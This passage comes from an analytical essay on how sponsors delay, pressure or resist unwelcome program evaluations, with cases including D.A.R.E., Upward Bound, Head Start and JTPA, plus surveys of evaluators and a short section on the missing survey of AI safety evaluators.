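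Westat sent NIDA a draft of its final report in February 2005. The results reached the news in August 2006, when GAO published its review of the study. The next month, an article in Slate accused NIDA and the White House of withholding the report for a year and a half while spending $220 million on the advertisements. NIDA had marked the report as delivered in June 2006.

The accusation is somewhat overstated. Westat delivered a draft in February 2005, so June 2006 may be when NIDA accepted the final version. Sixteen months is still a long time to finish a draft, especially when Westat's contracts ran only to June 2005. The $220 million is also too high an estimate of the spending an earlier release could have changed. It combines $120 million for fiscal 2005 and $100 million for fiscal 2006, and fiscal 2005 had begun four months before the draft arrived. Prompt publication could have influenced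 the 2006 funding and the president's request to raise it to $120 million for 2007.

Congress had seen at least some of the interim results, although Nancy Kingsbury, the GAO official in charge of research methods, told Youth Today's *Uh-Oh* that ONDCP hadn't been providing them. Westat's interim report of November 2002 had found little evidence of any benefit to young people, and congressional negotiators wrote that they were "deeply disturbed" by it. By then ONDCP had redesigned the campaign to target older teenagers and concentrate on marijuana, and had tightened its testing of new advertisements. The unpublished final report showed that the redesign hadn't worked either. Without that report, supporters could reasonably blame the bad results on the old campaign.

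ONDCP blamed GAO for the delay, saying that waiting for the auditors' assessment had held up its next evaluation. GAO answered that it had received the draft only in spring 2005 and needed time to check a study that had run for more than four years. Kingsbury told Slate that NIDA and the White House had strongly resisted giving GAO access. The audit doesn't explain why NIDA couldn't publish the study in the meantime, though it might be a good reason for ONDCP to wait before changing its plans.

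GAO's reviewers were concerned that Westat had enrolled about 30 percent fewer eligible households than census survey data implied, and that families with drug problems might have been the ones who stayed away. If so, Westat's survey should have found less marijuana use than other surveys did. It found about the same rate as a separate national household survey, 7.2 percent in 2000. GAO acknowledged that families with drug problems could have avoided both surveys, but it judged the findings credible and told Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding until ONDCP had good evidence of an approach that worked.

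ONDCP replied that the study's method was unsuited to advertising, though in 2001 it had praised the same evaluation as "thorough, rigorous, and independent". It also argued that the results were out of date, since it had launched a new campaign, Above the Influence, in November 2005. This was one of the sponsor's better arguments, and the delay had made it possible. Westat's last interviews were 26 months old when GAO's review appeared, and NIDA had held the draft for 18 of those months.

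The argument had some merit. *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) found less marijuana use among eighth-grade girls who lived where more of the new advertisements ran. That study wasn't randomized either, and it doesn't show whether the old campaign worked. In *Failure of Intervention or Failure of Evaluation*, Magura (2012) was still asking whether the campaign or its evaluation had failed.

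### Head Start's third-grade results

Head Start, the federal preschool program for poor children, is a harder case to judge. Congress ordered a national trial in 1998, and in 2002 researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 three- and four-year-olds to Head Start or to a comparison group. They collected the third-grade data in spring 2007 for the older children and spring 2008 for the younger ones. The final report is dated October 2012, but the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Head Start, released it on December 21, the Friday before Christmas. The report found that the program's early benefits had almost disappeared by third grade.

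Critics at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained about the wait of more than four years. The department released the report on a Friday in December 2012, a day that anyone who wanted to bury it would probably pick. The date is better evidence of how much attention the department wanted at that point than of what happened in the years before. The gap between the date on the cover and the release was also within the 12 weeks that British rules allow.

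The same study's first-year results, which showed modest benefits, came out about two years after the researchers finished collecting data. The first-grade results, in which most of those benefits had faded, took nearly four years, and the third-grade results took more than four and a half. The wait grew as the results got worse, which is what we'd expect if officials were delaying the reports deliberately. But the analysis also got harder each time, because the children had spread to more schools and there were more years of data to combine. And the department had already published the fading benefits in January 2010, so it had less to gain by holding back the third-grade report.

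The length of a delay is weak evidence of intent when a technical reason could plausibly explain it. Dated drafts and reviewers' comments would be much better evidence. The critics were right if the department had a complete draft in 2010 and spent two years asking for changes in wording, but they were probably wrong if the researchers were still cleaning data in 2011.

### Which cases come to light

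Case histories are good evidence of the order of events and of how findings were withheld or delayed. We know when NIESR's interim findings reached officials because Dawes had to answer questions about it in public, and we know when Westat delivered its draft because auditors checked. Those dates show how a sponsor can hold a finding for months without anyone refusing to publish it, which would be hard to reconstruct from a survey of evaluators.

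We can't tell from these cases how often sponsors withhold evaluations. Suppose sponsors withhold 10 of every 100 unwelcome studies, and one in five of those comes to light. The public hears about two. If sponsors withhold 40 and only one in 20 comes to light, the public still hears about two, although four times as many were withheld.

The known cases also attracted unusual scrutiny. Troubled Families was backed by a prime minister's promise, and it drew a leak to the BBC and a parliamentary inquiry. The anti-drug campaign had cost more than a billion dollars, and Congress had ordered GAO to look into it. An evaluation of a small training scheme in a department that gets little attention could go missing without anyone noticing. People also complain much less when a favorable study is late, so a collection of scandals will make unfavorable studies seem slower to appear than favorable ones,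 even if both take equally long.

All three reports eventually came out, so their release dates can be debated, but a study that a sponsor successfully hides has no release date. To find out how common such studies are, someone would have to start from a list of everything governments commissioned and check what happened to each study.

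## Case histories of findings that were published and then resisted

After a finding is published, people who run or like the program can still object that the researchers did a poor job, measured the wrong thing or studied a version that no longer exists, and sometimes they're right. Evaluations of two American programs, one teaching children to refuse drugs and one preparing teenagers for college, met with both sound objections and efforts to discredit or block research. A third program, in job training, lost most of its funding after a bad result.

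### D.A.R.E. and the review it wanted

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) sends uniformed police officers into classrooms. The Los Angeles police and school district started it in 1983. The original core course gave children in their last year of elementary school 17 weekly lessons on drugs, peer pressure, self-esteem and making decisions. More than half of US school districts used it in 1991–92 (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994, *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program*).

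D.A.R.E. America, the nonprofit behind the program, encouraged the Justice Department to carry out a national study, as the evaluator Dennis Rosenbaum recounts in *Just Say No to D.A.R.E* (2007). The department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), hired the Research Triangle Institute (RTI) in 1991. D.A.R.E. expected to benefit from the study and told its state coordinators that it would "give us ammunition" against critics, according to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue*.

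To assess D.A.R.E.'s results, RTI combined existing evaluations. It found 18 and kept the eight that had a comparison group, reliable measures and a way to adjust for differences that existed before the lessons. For each, it calculated an effect size, which is the difference between the average D.A.R.E. pupil and the average comparison pupil divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils vary. It also compared D.A.R.E. with 25 other programs for children of about the same age. Some relied on traditional teaching, and others had pupils practice refusing drugs and talk to one another.

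| Outcome right after the course | D.A.R.E. | Traditional programs | Interactive programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about drugs | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Attitudes toward drugs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Social skills | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Drug use | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

If pupils' scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.06 moves the average pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 52nd. The confidence interval for the effect included zero. The effect on tobacco use alone was small but probably not due to chance, and there was practically no effect on marijuana use.

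Ringwalt and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses. Few 11-year-olds use drugs, so there was little drug use to prevent yet. Most of the comparison pupils had probably received some other drug education, which would make D.A.R.E. look less effective than it was. The interactive programs were mostly small projects run by university researchers, and a program may lose some of its effect when thousands of police officers deliver it. But six of the eight evaluations contained an error that favored D.A.R.E. Researchers assigned whole schools to the program but analyzed pupils as if each had been assigned separately, which makes chance differences look significant.

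### The campaign against the study

RTI presented preliminary results at a conference in San Diego in March 1993 and asked D.A.R.E. America, among others, to respond. D.A.R.E. attacked the study in public and lobbied NIJ to quash it. NIJ refused to endorse the report, saying that it was following the advice of peer reviewers and that D.A.R.E.'s pressure had not influenced the decision.

RTI submitted its full report on September 27, 1994, according to the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) publication *Past and Future Direction of the D.A.R.E. Program* (1994). In October, a one-page government flyer described the study's findings on D.A.R.E.'s popularity and the demand for more of it, and gave two sentences to the findings on drug use, according to Reason's *Drug Prevention Placebo*. Reason is a libertarian magazine and the article is hostile to D.A.R.E., but it quotes both sides at length.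 NIJ's director, Jeremy Travis, wrote that reviewers had questioned the study's "scientific validity". Susan Ennett, one of the researchers, replied that NIJ had been commenting on drafts for three years and that outsiders had reviewed the work four times.

In September 1994, the American Journal of Public Health published *A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994). The journal's editor told Reason that the reviewers had all thought it first rate. D.A.R.E. America's spokeswoman admitted calling the journal before publication, and the journal's director of publication said of D.A.R.E., "They tried to intimidate us."

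NIJ's explanation could be sincere. Reviewers often disagree, and a research agency should be able to turn down weak work even when a program's supporters also want it rejected. The full report also contained surveys and school visits that the journal article left out. But NIJ was willing to advertise the survey results, so it presumably objected to the analysis of drug use, which the journal's reviewers had praised. That analysis has held up well. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) combined 20 studies and again found an effect on drug use that was less than small.

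D.A.R.E.'s president, Glenn Levant, a former deputy police chief, attacked the researchers personally. He said they wanted the police officers' work for themselves and accused critics of favoring drug legalization. When a Kentucky study found no long-term effect in 1999, he called it "voodoo science". *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice* (Berman and Fox, 2009) reports Rosenbaum's allegation that D.A.R.E. had used lawyers to threaten or sue critics and that this had ruined careers. One of D.A.R.E.'s regional directors later told Berman and Fox that Levant had been defensive because the program was "his baby".

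D.A.R.E. also had a respectable argument, because it had introduced a revised course in the fall of 1994. The government's flyer suggested that the new version might need a new evaluation, which would be reasonable after a real overhaul. But Richard Clayton, who was evaluating D.A.R.E. in Kentucky, said the curriculum had only "slightly changed". If every revision invalidated earlier results, a program could avoid ever failing an evaluation by revising its course often enough.

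### Why school districts kept D.A.R.E.

Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use research, assumed that schools kept D.A.R.E. because they hadn't noticed the evidence. She and two colleagues tested this assumption in *Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation* (Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, 2005) by interviewing decision makers in 16 districts, four each in Colorado, Illinois, Kentucky and Massachusetts. All four states had already had large evaluations of D.A.R.E., so local officials were more likely than most to know the results. Eight of the districts were using the program when the study began in 2001, and eight weren't.

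Weiss's assumption was wrong. Few of the officials had read the research, but nearly all had heard about it, and some had kept newspaper clippings to show the interviewers. Six districts had dropped D.A.R.E. within the previous few years, and the findings had played a part in each decision. In one Illinois district, the process started with a critical magazine article that the health coordinator's husband had saved for her.

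Some of the officials who kept D.A.R.E. had never expected an hour a week in fifth grade to change what a teenager did years later, and one school board member called the idea "silly". They valued the program because children got to know a police officer and the police and the schools had begun talking to each other. A Massachusetts police chief said that if he needed anything from the schools, he could just pick up the phone. After the Columbine shootings, D.A.R.E. officers helped reassure students at a nearby Colorado high school that it was safe to come back.

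Improving attitudes toward the police is a decent reason to keep a program, and the officials weren't making it up, since RTI had found a small improvement (an effect size of 0.13). But that is a reason to fund a police outreach program, and D.A.R.E. got federal money meant for preventing drug use. Officials can defend almost any program if they can cite whatever it does well instead of what it was meant to do.

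Others said their own D.A.R.E. program was better than average. A few must have been right, since an average effect near zero leaves room for some good sites, but they relied mostly on anecdotes. Weiss described the mixture as "rationality and rationalization". The usual excuses for an unwelcome result work well because each is sometimes true. Weiss listed them in an interview, Center for Court Innovation's *Carol Weiss, Professor of Educational Policy Emerita* (2008): the study isn't very good, the program hasn't run long enough, or the staff weren't skillful.

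We can't generalize from sixteen districts to the whole country, especially since Weiss's team chose states where the evidence was well known. But the study does show that making people aware of a finding may not be enough. It also suggests that findings take hold slowly. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes from Weiss's class, many of these districts were cutting back or dropping D.A.R.E. about eight years after the first evaluations, partly because teenage drug use no longer seemed like a crisis.

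### Imposed use and the new curriculum

In a companion paper, the same three researchers described "imposed use," in which a higher authority, usually a funder, requires the people below it to act on research. Evidence can then affect a program whether or not anyone local is persuaded by it. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a government that funds only programs backed by research.

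In its 1998 budget, Congress gave recipients of federal drug prevention grants two years to show that their programs worked. In early 2001 the Department of Education published a list of nine "exemplary" programs and 33 "promising" ones, and D.A.R.E. wasn't on it. Officials weren't sure whether unlisted programs would lose their eligibility, but Patton (2008), in *Intended Uses of Findings*, reports that the threat made administrators in some districts feel forced to drop D.A.R.E. despite local support.

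Imposed use gets around most of the resistance that Weiss's team found. A superintendent who thinks the local program is an exception still has to deal with the list. But imposed use also makes districts depend on whoever writes the list. Patton worries about overuse, in which officials treat weak results as definitive or force a program on places unlike those where researchers tested it. Programs can also benefit from a list by finding a friendly evaluator. I still expect imposed use to do more than further press coverage, because the districts had already read the earlier stories.

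The same pressure helped persuade D.A.R.E.'s leaders to meet their critics in a Washington hotel in May 1998, at the urging of Congress and two federal departments. Rosenbaum complained that D.A.R.E.'s website quoted one of his studies on the program's benefits but omitted the finding that they wore off. D.A.R.E. agreed to remove the quotation. A few months later the two sides were outlining a new curriculum together, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, put up $13.7 million to develop and test it.

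The new course targeted seventh and ninth graders and replaced much of the lecturing with discussion. Early results showed small improvements in attitudes and refusal skills. The final results, published in 2009 by project leader Zili Sloboda, showed that students who hadn't been drinking or smoking at the start were more likely to do so later if they had taken the course. *The Role of Law Enforcement Officers/Police in Drug Prevention within Educational Settings*, a later review, lists that study among those that found negative effects.

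D.A.R.E. then adopted a different curriculum, keepin' it REAL, which other researchers had developed for middle schools. In 2018 it hired outside evaluators to test the elementary version, according to D.A.R.E. America's *An Evaluation of the “D.A.R.E.: keepin’ it REAL” Elementary School Program* (2022). The team included William Hansen, who had once accused D.A.R.E. of copying one of his early programs. The pandemic disrupted much of the data collection. Hansen, Beamon and colleagues surveyed 6,122 pupils at the start and got usable answers from 1,486 of them a year later (*D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum*, 2023). With three-quarters of the pupils missing, the study provides little evidence about whether the program works.

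### Upward Bound and the project that counted for a quarter

Upward Bound is a federal program that began in the 1960s. It prepares high school students for college whose families are poor or whose parents don't have a college degree. Colleges run most of the local projects, which offer tutoring and classes during the school year and a summer program on campus. In the early 1990s the Department of Education hired the research firm Mathematica to evaluate the program. Mathematica chose 67 projects to represent the country and randomly assigned about 2,800 eligible applicants to Upward Bound or to a control group.

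The final report came out in 2009, when the students were seven to nine years past their expected high school graduation. Mathematica found that Upward Bound had no detectable effect on whether they enrolled in college or earned a bachelor's degree. More of the program group had earned vocational certificates, and students who hadn't originally expected to finish a bachelor's degree seemed to gain more than the rest.

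Critics focused on the weights. Each sampled project represented others like it, and its students counted for more if it represented many. One project carried about 26 percent of the total weight. Suppose the other 66 projects raised the share of students earning degrees by 4 percentage points, and in this one project the Upward Bound group did 11 points worse than the control group. The weighted average would be 0.74 × 4 − 0.26 × 11, or about 0.1 points, so the program would appear to have almost no effect even though it worked in nearly every project.

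Those effects are invented, but the project's weight was real. Margaret Cahalan, who had helped oversee the study for the Department of Education, argued that the project was a poor stand-in for those it represented and that its control group had started out with better prospects than its Upward Bound group. When she excluded the project, she found positive effects, including on bachelor's degrees. She later continued this work at the research arm of the Council for Opportunity in Education, the association of Upward Bound's providers.

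Mathematica also had reasons to keep that project in the analysis. Its weights followed from how it had drawn the sample, and without the project the sample no longer represented the whole country. Researchers who drop an awkward site after seeing the results can often get the answer they want. But a national estimate that depends so heavily on one site is fragile, regardless of who raises the objection. Many control students had also found similar help elsewhere, so the trial compared Upward Bound with whatever other help was available. The study is poor grounds for calling Upward Bound a failure, and the reanalysis is weaker evidence of success than an ordinary trial with the same result would have been.

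The providers' association also fought the next evaluation. In 2006 the Department of Education told new grantees that they might have to recruit more students than they could serve, so that evaluators could assign some to a control group. The association called it unethical to recruit poor teenagers and then turn them away. The objection has some merit, because recruiters would be raising hopes they knew they would disappoint. But the number of places stayed the same, and a lottery is a fair way to assign places when there aren't enough. The Higher Education Opportunity Act of 2008 barred the department from requiring grantees to recruit students for a control group, and the department abandoned the study. The act did order an evaluation of which practices worked best, which is an easier question for providers to accept than whether the program works at all.

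### Telling criticism from a campaign

The association had the same interest in both fights, so its motives don't help much in judging its arguments. Anyone with the data could test the objection about weights by changing the disputed number and seeing whether the predicted result followed. Levant's claim that researchers wanted the officers' jobs included nothing anyone could check, and the findings would have been just as sound if it were true. The fight over the control group was different because winning it meant there would be no new data to argue about.

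Patton calls it justified nonuse when people set aside a study because it is weak or late, and aggressive nonuse when they attack it because they dislike the results. A good way to tell them apart is to look at how critics treat studies they like. At the 1998 meeting, D.A.R.E. promoted a favorable study that Clayton said "wouldn't get a C minus" in an undergraduate class. D.A.R.E. accepted that study but considered RTI's eight evaluations too weak, so its objection wasn't about methods.

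Reanalysis also needs data. Cahalan could reanalyze Mathematica's study because she had the students' records. An outsider who doubts an AI company's account of a safety test usually lacks comparable records, and so may be unable to prove even a valid criticism.

### The job training study that moved money

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) paid for training and job search help for poor adults and young people. The Department of Labor commissioned a trial of the program, the National JTPA Study, which the research organizations Abt Associates and MDRC ran. Between 1987 and 1989 they randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants in 16 places, two-thirds to the program and one-third to a control group.

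Over 30 months, the program raised adult women's earnings by about 10 percent and adult men's by about 5 percent. Young people who had left school gained nothing. In the first 18 months, young men in the program earned about 8 percent less than the control group, perhaps because they had given up work to train, and they didn't make up the difference later.

The early results came out in 1993, and the Labor Department used them to argue for spending less on the youth program. In 1995 Congress cut the program's budget by about 80 percent, to less than $130 million a year. Evaluators still cite this as a rare case of a trial changing a large budget.

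The study had flaws that an opponent could have used against it. The researchers approached more than 200 local agencies to find 16 that would take part, so the results might not hold for the rest. About a third of the people assigned to the program never enrolled, and many in the control group got training elsewhere. These problems are at least as serious as those in RTI's review of D.A.R.E., but they did much less damage to the finding, so research quality can't explain why the two findings fared differently.

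Organized support explains more of the resistance. Upward Bound had colleges across the country behind it and an association in Washington that spoke for them. D.A.R.E. had police chiefs, parents and politicians who liked the publicity. The JTPA youth program had local administrators, but the poor high school dropouts it served weren't going to come to hearings in large numbers to defend it.

The programs were also funded differently. JTPA's youth program had its own line in the federal budget, so Congress could cut it with a single vote. Thousands of school districts and police departments decided separately whether to keep D.A.R.E., and in many places the police paid the officers' salaries. A school in RTI's study got the course for free, so dropping it would have saved the school nothing. Upward Bound also had its own federal funding, and in 2005 the White House proposed ending the program,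 citing poor results. Congress refused, which suggests that central control of the budget makes a cut possible but doesn't make it likely.

The JTPA finding was helped by its timing, because it arrived when a new administration was deciding which training programs to back. Two years later, a Congress looking for savings made the deepest cut. Adult training, which the same study supported, got no comparable increase. Legislators acted on the half of the evidence that justified saving money, so even in this case officials were partly using a study to do what they already wanted.

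## Surveys of evaluators under pressure and counts of unpublished studies

The fights over D.A.R.E. and Upward Bound were public, but most arguments between sponsors and evaluators are about drafts that nobody else sees. Researchers have surveyed evaluators to find out how common these arguments are, and a retired British judge tried to count the studies that were never published.

Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, asked a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association whether a key stakeholder had ever pressed them to misrepresent findings. Thirty-seven percent replied. Morris (2009) gave the number of respondents as 940 in a conference paper with the same title. Of those who replied, 42 percent had faced such pressure, and 70 percent of that group had faced it more than once. The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look better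 than the evaluator thought they were. In nearly 40 percent of episodes, the evaluator believed the stakeholder knew this would misrepresent the findings.

Nearly two-thirds of the sample didn't answer, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 16 percent, if none of those people had ever faced pressure, to about 79 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had faced pressure were probably more willing to reply, so 42 percent may be too high.

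In *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators Than Others?* (2017), Pleger, Sager and colleagues compared the American results with surveys from Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, pressure came most often from the person who had hired the evaluator. Requests ranged from more positive wording to outright misinterpretation of the results, according to Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016). Among evaluators who had faced pressure, 49 percent in Germany and 90 percent in Switzerland had faced it more than once. Evaluators who have done more studies have had more chances to face pressure repeatedly, so this gap doesn't show that Swiss sponsors are worse than German ones.

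*Don’t tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) reported that about half of the Swiss evaluators surveyed had experienced pressure. Sponsors had asked 60 percent, presumably of those who had experienced pressure, to distort the content of their results. Pressure was more common in summative evaluations, which judge how well a policy worked, than in formative ones, which look for ways to improve it.

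### British academics and the choice of questions

*Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014) describes a survey about particular reports instead of whole careers. Staff and students on an undergraduate research course at the London School of Economics found 215 reports on government-commissioned research online and traced the academics among the authors. They added more names from university websites, emailed 357 people and got 204 replies (57 percent). They left out researchers at commercial firms, none of whom had answered their early approaches. This is a serious gap because a firm like Ecorys or Westat probably needs the next government contract more than a professor does.

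The group asked respondents whether, as they finalized their most recent report, the sponsor had requested substantial changes, meaning ones "that affect the interpretation of your findings or the weight" given to them. A third had received one or two such requests, 19 percent had received more than two, and 46 percent had received none. Among the 89 researchers who got requests, 74 percent reached a compromise, 20 percent made the changes and 5 percent made none. One researcher described an official who demanded a set of figures, expecting them to make the program look good, and then wanted them taken out. The department's team emailed and phoned four or five times a day, and the figures were eventually removed from the executive summary.

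Reports that ended in a compromise supported the government's policy 52 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the sponsor had made no requests. The difference could easily be chance, and the group concluded that academics had mostly resisted. It also warned that academics like to appear independent because they have reputations to protect. The comparison could also hide an effect of pressure, because officials have most reason to request changes when a draft is critical. If the drafts that drew requests started out more critical than the rest and ended up about equally supportive, the pressure worked.

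The group found a much larger difference depending on who set the research questions at the start of a project. When researchers chose their own questions, 23 percent of the reports supported the policy, compared with 50 percent when the department set them and 57 percent when the two sides developed them together. Departments may give researchers more freedom on subjects where they already expect criticism, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole gap. But some respondents described direct interference with the design. One said that officials had ruled out a realistic control group, and another said that officials had replaced the sample of case studies with one more sympathetic to the policy.

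Respondents often got on well with the officials who managed research, some of whom protected them from colleagues in charge of the policy. Steering groups could be harder to deal with, and one researcher had to discuss a critical report in front of people whose livelihoods depended on the program. Only 4 percent of respondents thought ministers would act on research that contradicted their views.

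### When a request improves the report

Evaluators were asked to make substantial changes to about half of the British reports, but some of those requests may have been good ones. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators shouldn't be above criticism, because they make mistakes and sponsors often know the program better. *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion* (Pleger and Sager, 2018) proposes separating useful comments from harmful pressure by sorting influence according to whether it helps or harms the evaluation and whether the client exerts it directly or indirectly.

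| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the evaluation | Betterment, such as pointing out a weak passage | Support, such as supplying data early |
| Harms the evaluation | Distortion, such as demanding that evaluators cut a result | Undermining, such as causing delay with repeated amendments |

*Don't you forget about me* (Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn, 2022) describes three questions evaluators ask to tell helpful client influence from harmful influence. The first is whether the client knows what they are doing (awareness), the second is whether the consequences lower the evaluation's quality (intention), and the third is whether the consequences violate scientific standards (accordance). The influence is more destructive the more often the answer is yes, and accordance counts most.

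In the imaginary coaching trial, a policy official might ask the evaluators to replace "no detectable effect" with "early signs of promise". This would be distortion, because the request is explicit and the answer to all three questions is yes. The official is aware of what the change does, having read the results and knowing that the new phrase sounds better. The change would make the report worse, because readers would no longer learn that the trial had failed to detect an effect. It would also break scientific standards by presenting a gap that could be due to chance as a sign of success.

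If the official had asked the evaluators to add that the trial couldn't rule out a small benefit, the request would have been betterment, because the addition is true and useful. But that official would also have known what they were doing, so the answer to the first question is yes even for a helpful comment. The question about intention is really about consequences. In practice, the evaluator has to decide whether the new sentence is accurate, and the scheme is mainly useful for getting people to ask that.

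Schmidli and her co-authors used the scheme to survey American clients. They sent more than 55,000 emails and got 62 usable cases, so their percentages can't represent clients in general. Of the 26 clients who answered all the relevant questions, 84 percent admitted to at least one kind of influence that the researchers classed as destructive. The most common was asking evaluators to rephrase a judgment, which can be proper, as the researchers acknowledge for some of these requests. None of the 32 clients who answered a separate question recalled an evaluator accusing them of pressure. Some may have forgotten, but evaluators often seem to feel pressured without telling the client.

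### From pressured evaluators to distorted evaluations

In the American survey, 42 percent of evaluators had faced pressure at some point in their careers. The share of evaluations that sponsors distort is a different figure, because most evaluators work on many studies and they often refuse to give in. Morris and Clark's respondents thought that the pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16 percent of episodes.

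Suppose 100 evaluators have each done ten evaluations, with no overlap, or 1,000 in total. If they match the survey, 58 have never faced pressure, 13 have faced it once and 29 more than once. The survey's published summary doesn't give the average number of episodes for those 29, but it must be between two and ten if each evaluation counts as at most one episode.

| Average for the 29 evaluators | Evaluations with pressure | Evaluations distorted (16% of those) |
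|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 11 |
| 4 | 129 | 21 |
| 10 | 303 | 48 |

The same 42 percent is therefore consistent with a distortion rate anywhere from about 1 to 5 percent of evaluations. If each evaluator had done 30 studies instead of ten, the low end of that range would be about 0.4 percent.

These rates could be too low. The evaluators themselves judged whether a report had ended up misleading, and few people like to admit that they gave in to pressure. Some may soften a finding before anyone asks, which the LSE group calls "docility", and a sponsor who rules out a control group at the start may never need to dispute the results. The rates could also be too high, because several evaluators on one team can each report the same episode. Distortion probably isn't spread evenly. If the Swiss pattern holds elsewhere, it is more common in studies that judge whether a policy worked, which are the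 ones most likely to affect budget decisions.

The British respondents described their latest report rather than their whole careers. But the group asked about substantial changes of any kind, good or bad, so its 52 percent isn't a distortion rate either. To calculate one, someone would have to compare the drafts with the published reports and judge whether each change was a distortion.

### Sedley's attempt to count

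The LSE group found most of its respondents through published reports, so it would have missed many authors whose only study never appeared. Stephen Sedley, a former Court of Appeal judge, looked for the missing studies directly in an inquiry set up in 2015 by Sense about Science, a campaigning charity of which he was a trustee. *Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016) describes how the inquiry sent freedom of information requests to 24 ministerial departments and two agencies. It asked for details of every study they had commissioned between July 2013 and July 2015, how many were still unpublished, and how complete their public databases were.

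Four departments and both agencies supplied full lists, and another four departments had public databases. Seven departments, including the Treasury and the Home Office, refused because finding the answer would cost more than the legal limit, generally £600 for a ministerial department. Two others gave the same reason for not saying whether their public lists were complete. Sedley writes that ten departments refused on cost, but the list of replies shows only these nine. The Ministry of Defence's research arm had about 1,000 studies running in any one year and said finding the details could take up to 160 working days.

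Sedley could therefore count the departments that kept track of their research, but not the studies that had gone missing. If a department has published 90 reports and has no list of what it commissioned, an outsider can't tell whether it commissioned 100 studies and left 10 percent unpublished, or commissioned 150 and left 40 percent unpublished. Publication rates from departments with full lists can't be used to estimate the rates for the others, because a department that tracks its research is probably also better at publishing it.

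Even a full list of studies doesn't show which ones were withheld, because some unpublished studies may not be finished. A study commissioned in June 2015, for example, would rarely be finished by July. To spot a late report, an outsider needs to know when it was due, but the environment department's otherwise good database had no field for the intended publication date. Departments also disagreed about what counted as research. The Department of Health didn't include consultancy work, so the publication rules didn't cover it.

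Some studies disappear without anyone hiding them. Sedley used "ghost research" to mean studies known only to the officials who commissioned them, which are lost when those officials change jobs. Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, took the inquiry mostly as evidence of disorder. That is a fair reading of the departments' replies, but bad records also make deliberate suppression harder to detect. Sedley found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, and thought they probably published most external studies without undue delay. Both findings are weak evidence because so many departments couldn't say what they had commissioned.

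Sedley fell back on nine cases, mostly from press reports. Some had good evidence of political delay, but the cases also show how hard it is to decide what to count. The inquiry was about research by outsiders, yet government staff produced the work in four cases, including a comparison of drug laws and an analysis of immigration and jobs. In another, an MP accused the health department of delaying a study of minimum alcohol prices, but the researchers said they had agreed from the start to publish alongside the government's response to a consultation.

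A list doesn't guarantee prompt publication. The Department for Communities and Local Government was one of the four departments that gave Sedley everything, yet it was still delaying the Troubled Families evaluation at the time. Sedley nevertheless recommended a single public register for all departments. A year later, a member of the House of Lords was still asking the government about the register, according to Hansard (2017).

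### The missing survey of AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of AI evaluators or of safety staff at AI companies, so we don't know what share of them have been pressed by a company to soften a finding. The figures for program evaluators are a poor substitute because the contracts and sponsors are different. Nor can we estimate the share from individual disputes, such as the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

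A useful survey would ask each evaluator about their most recent test, what the company wanted changed, and what the report finally said. It should also cover the choice of tests, since the British results suggest that sponsors have the most influence there. Anonymity would be difficult because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. The LSE group had a similar problem and couldn't compare government departments, because some had commissioned so few reports that readers might have identified the authors.

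Anyone trying to count unpublished AI evaluations would face the same problem Sedley did. The 449 reports that Casper's team reviewed for the Belfer Center don't show how many other tests companies commissioned and never released.

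## Experiments on how decision makers respond to findings

Surveys of evaluators can measure how often sponsors pressure them, but not how officials interpret a report. If a department does nothing about a finding, its officials may have misread it, understood it but not believed it, or believed it but never got around to acting. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, so researchers have tried to separate them by giving politicians and civil servants evidence under controlled conditions and, in two cases, by checking later what their governments did.

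### Reading the same numbers differently

For *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) emailed a survey to all 2,445 city councilors in Denmark and got 954 responses. Danish councils are responsible for schools and roads, and councilors often argue about how much of this work private firms should do. The researchers asked the councilors for their views on this question. Later in the survey, they showed some of them made-up figures on two schools and asked which school performed better.

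At one school, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 weren't. At the other, 47 were satisfied and 9 weren't. The second school has a higher share of satisfied parents, 84 percent against 77, so anyone who compares only the number of satisfied parents gets the answer wrong. Some councilors, chosen at random, saw the schools labeled "public" and "private", while others saw the same figures for schools A and B. The researchers also varied which school had the better figures. The remaining councilors did the same exercise for road maintenance.

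With neutral labels, about three-quarters of councilors answered correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. With the public and private labels, politics mattered a lot. These are the estimated shares of correct answers from councilors at the two ends of the opinion scale:

| Better performer | Councilors whose views the result suited | Councilors whose views it contradicted |
|---|---|---|
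| Private school | 98% | 56% |
| Public school | 92% | 42% |
| Private road contractor | 89% | 38% |
| Public road service | 84% | 61% |

The effect of politics was statistically significant in every case except the public road service. About a quarter of the councilors were at the pro-public end of the scale, so the table reflects more than a few councilors with extreme views.

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to support the conclusion one already prefers. There are more charitable explanations. A councilor who has seen many good public schools might reasonably doubt one small table, although the question asked only about the figures given. Others may have used the survey to back their own side, and would have been more careful with a real contract at stake.

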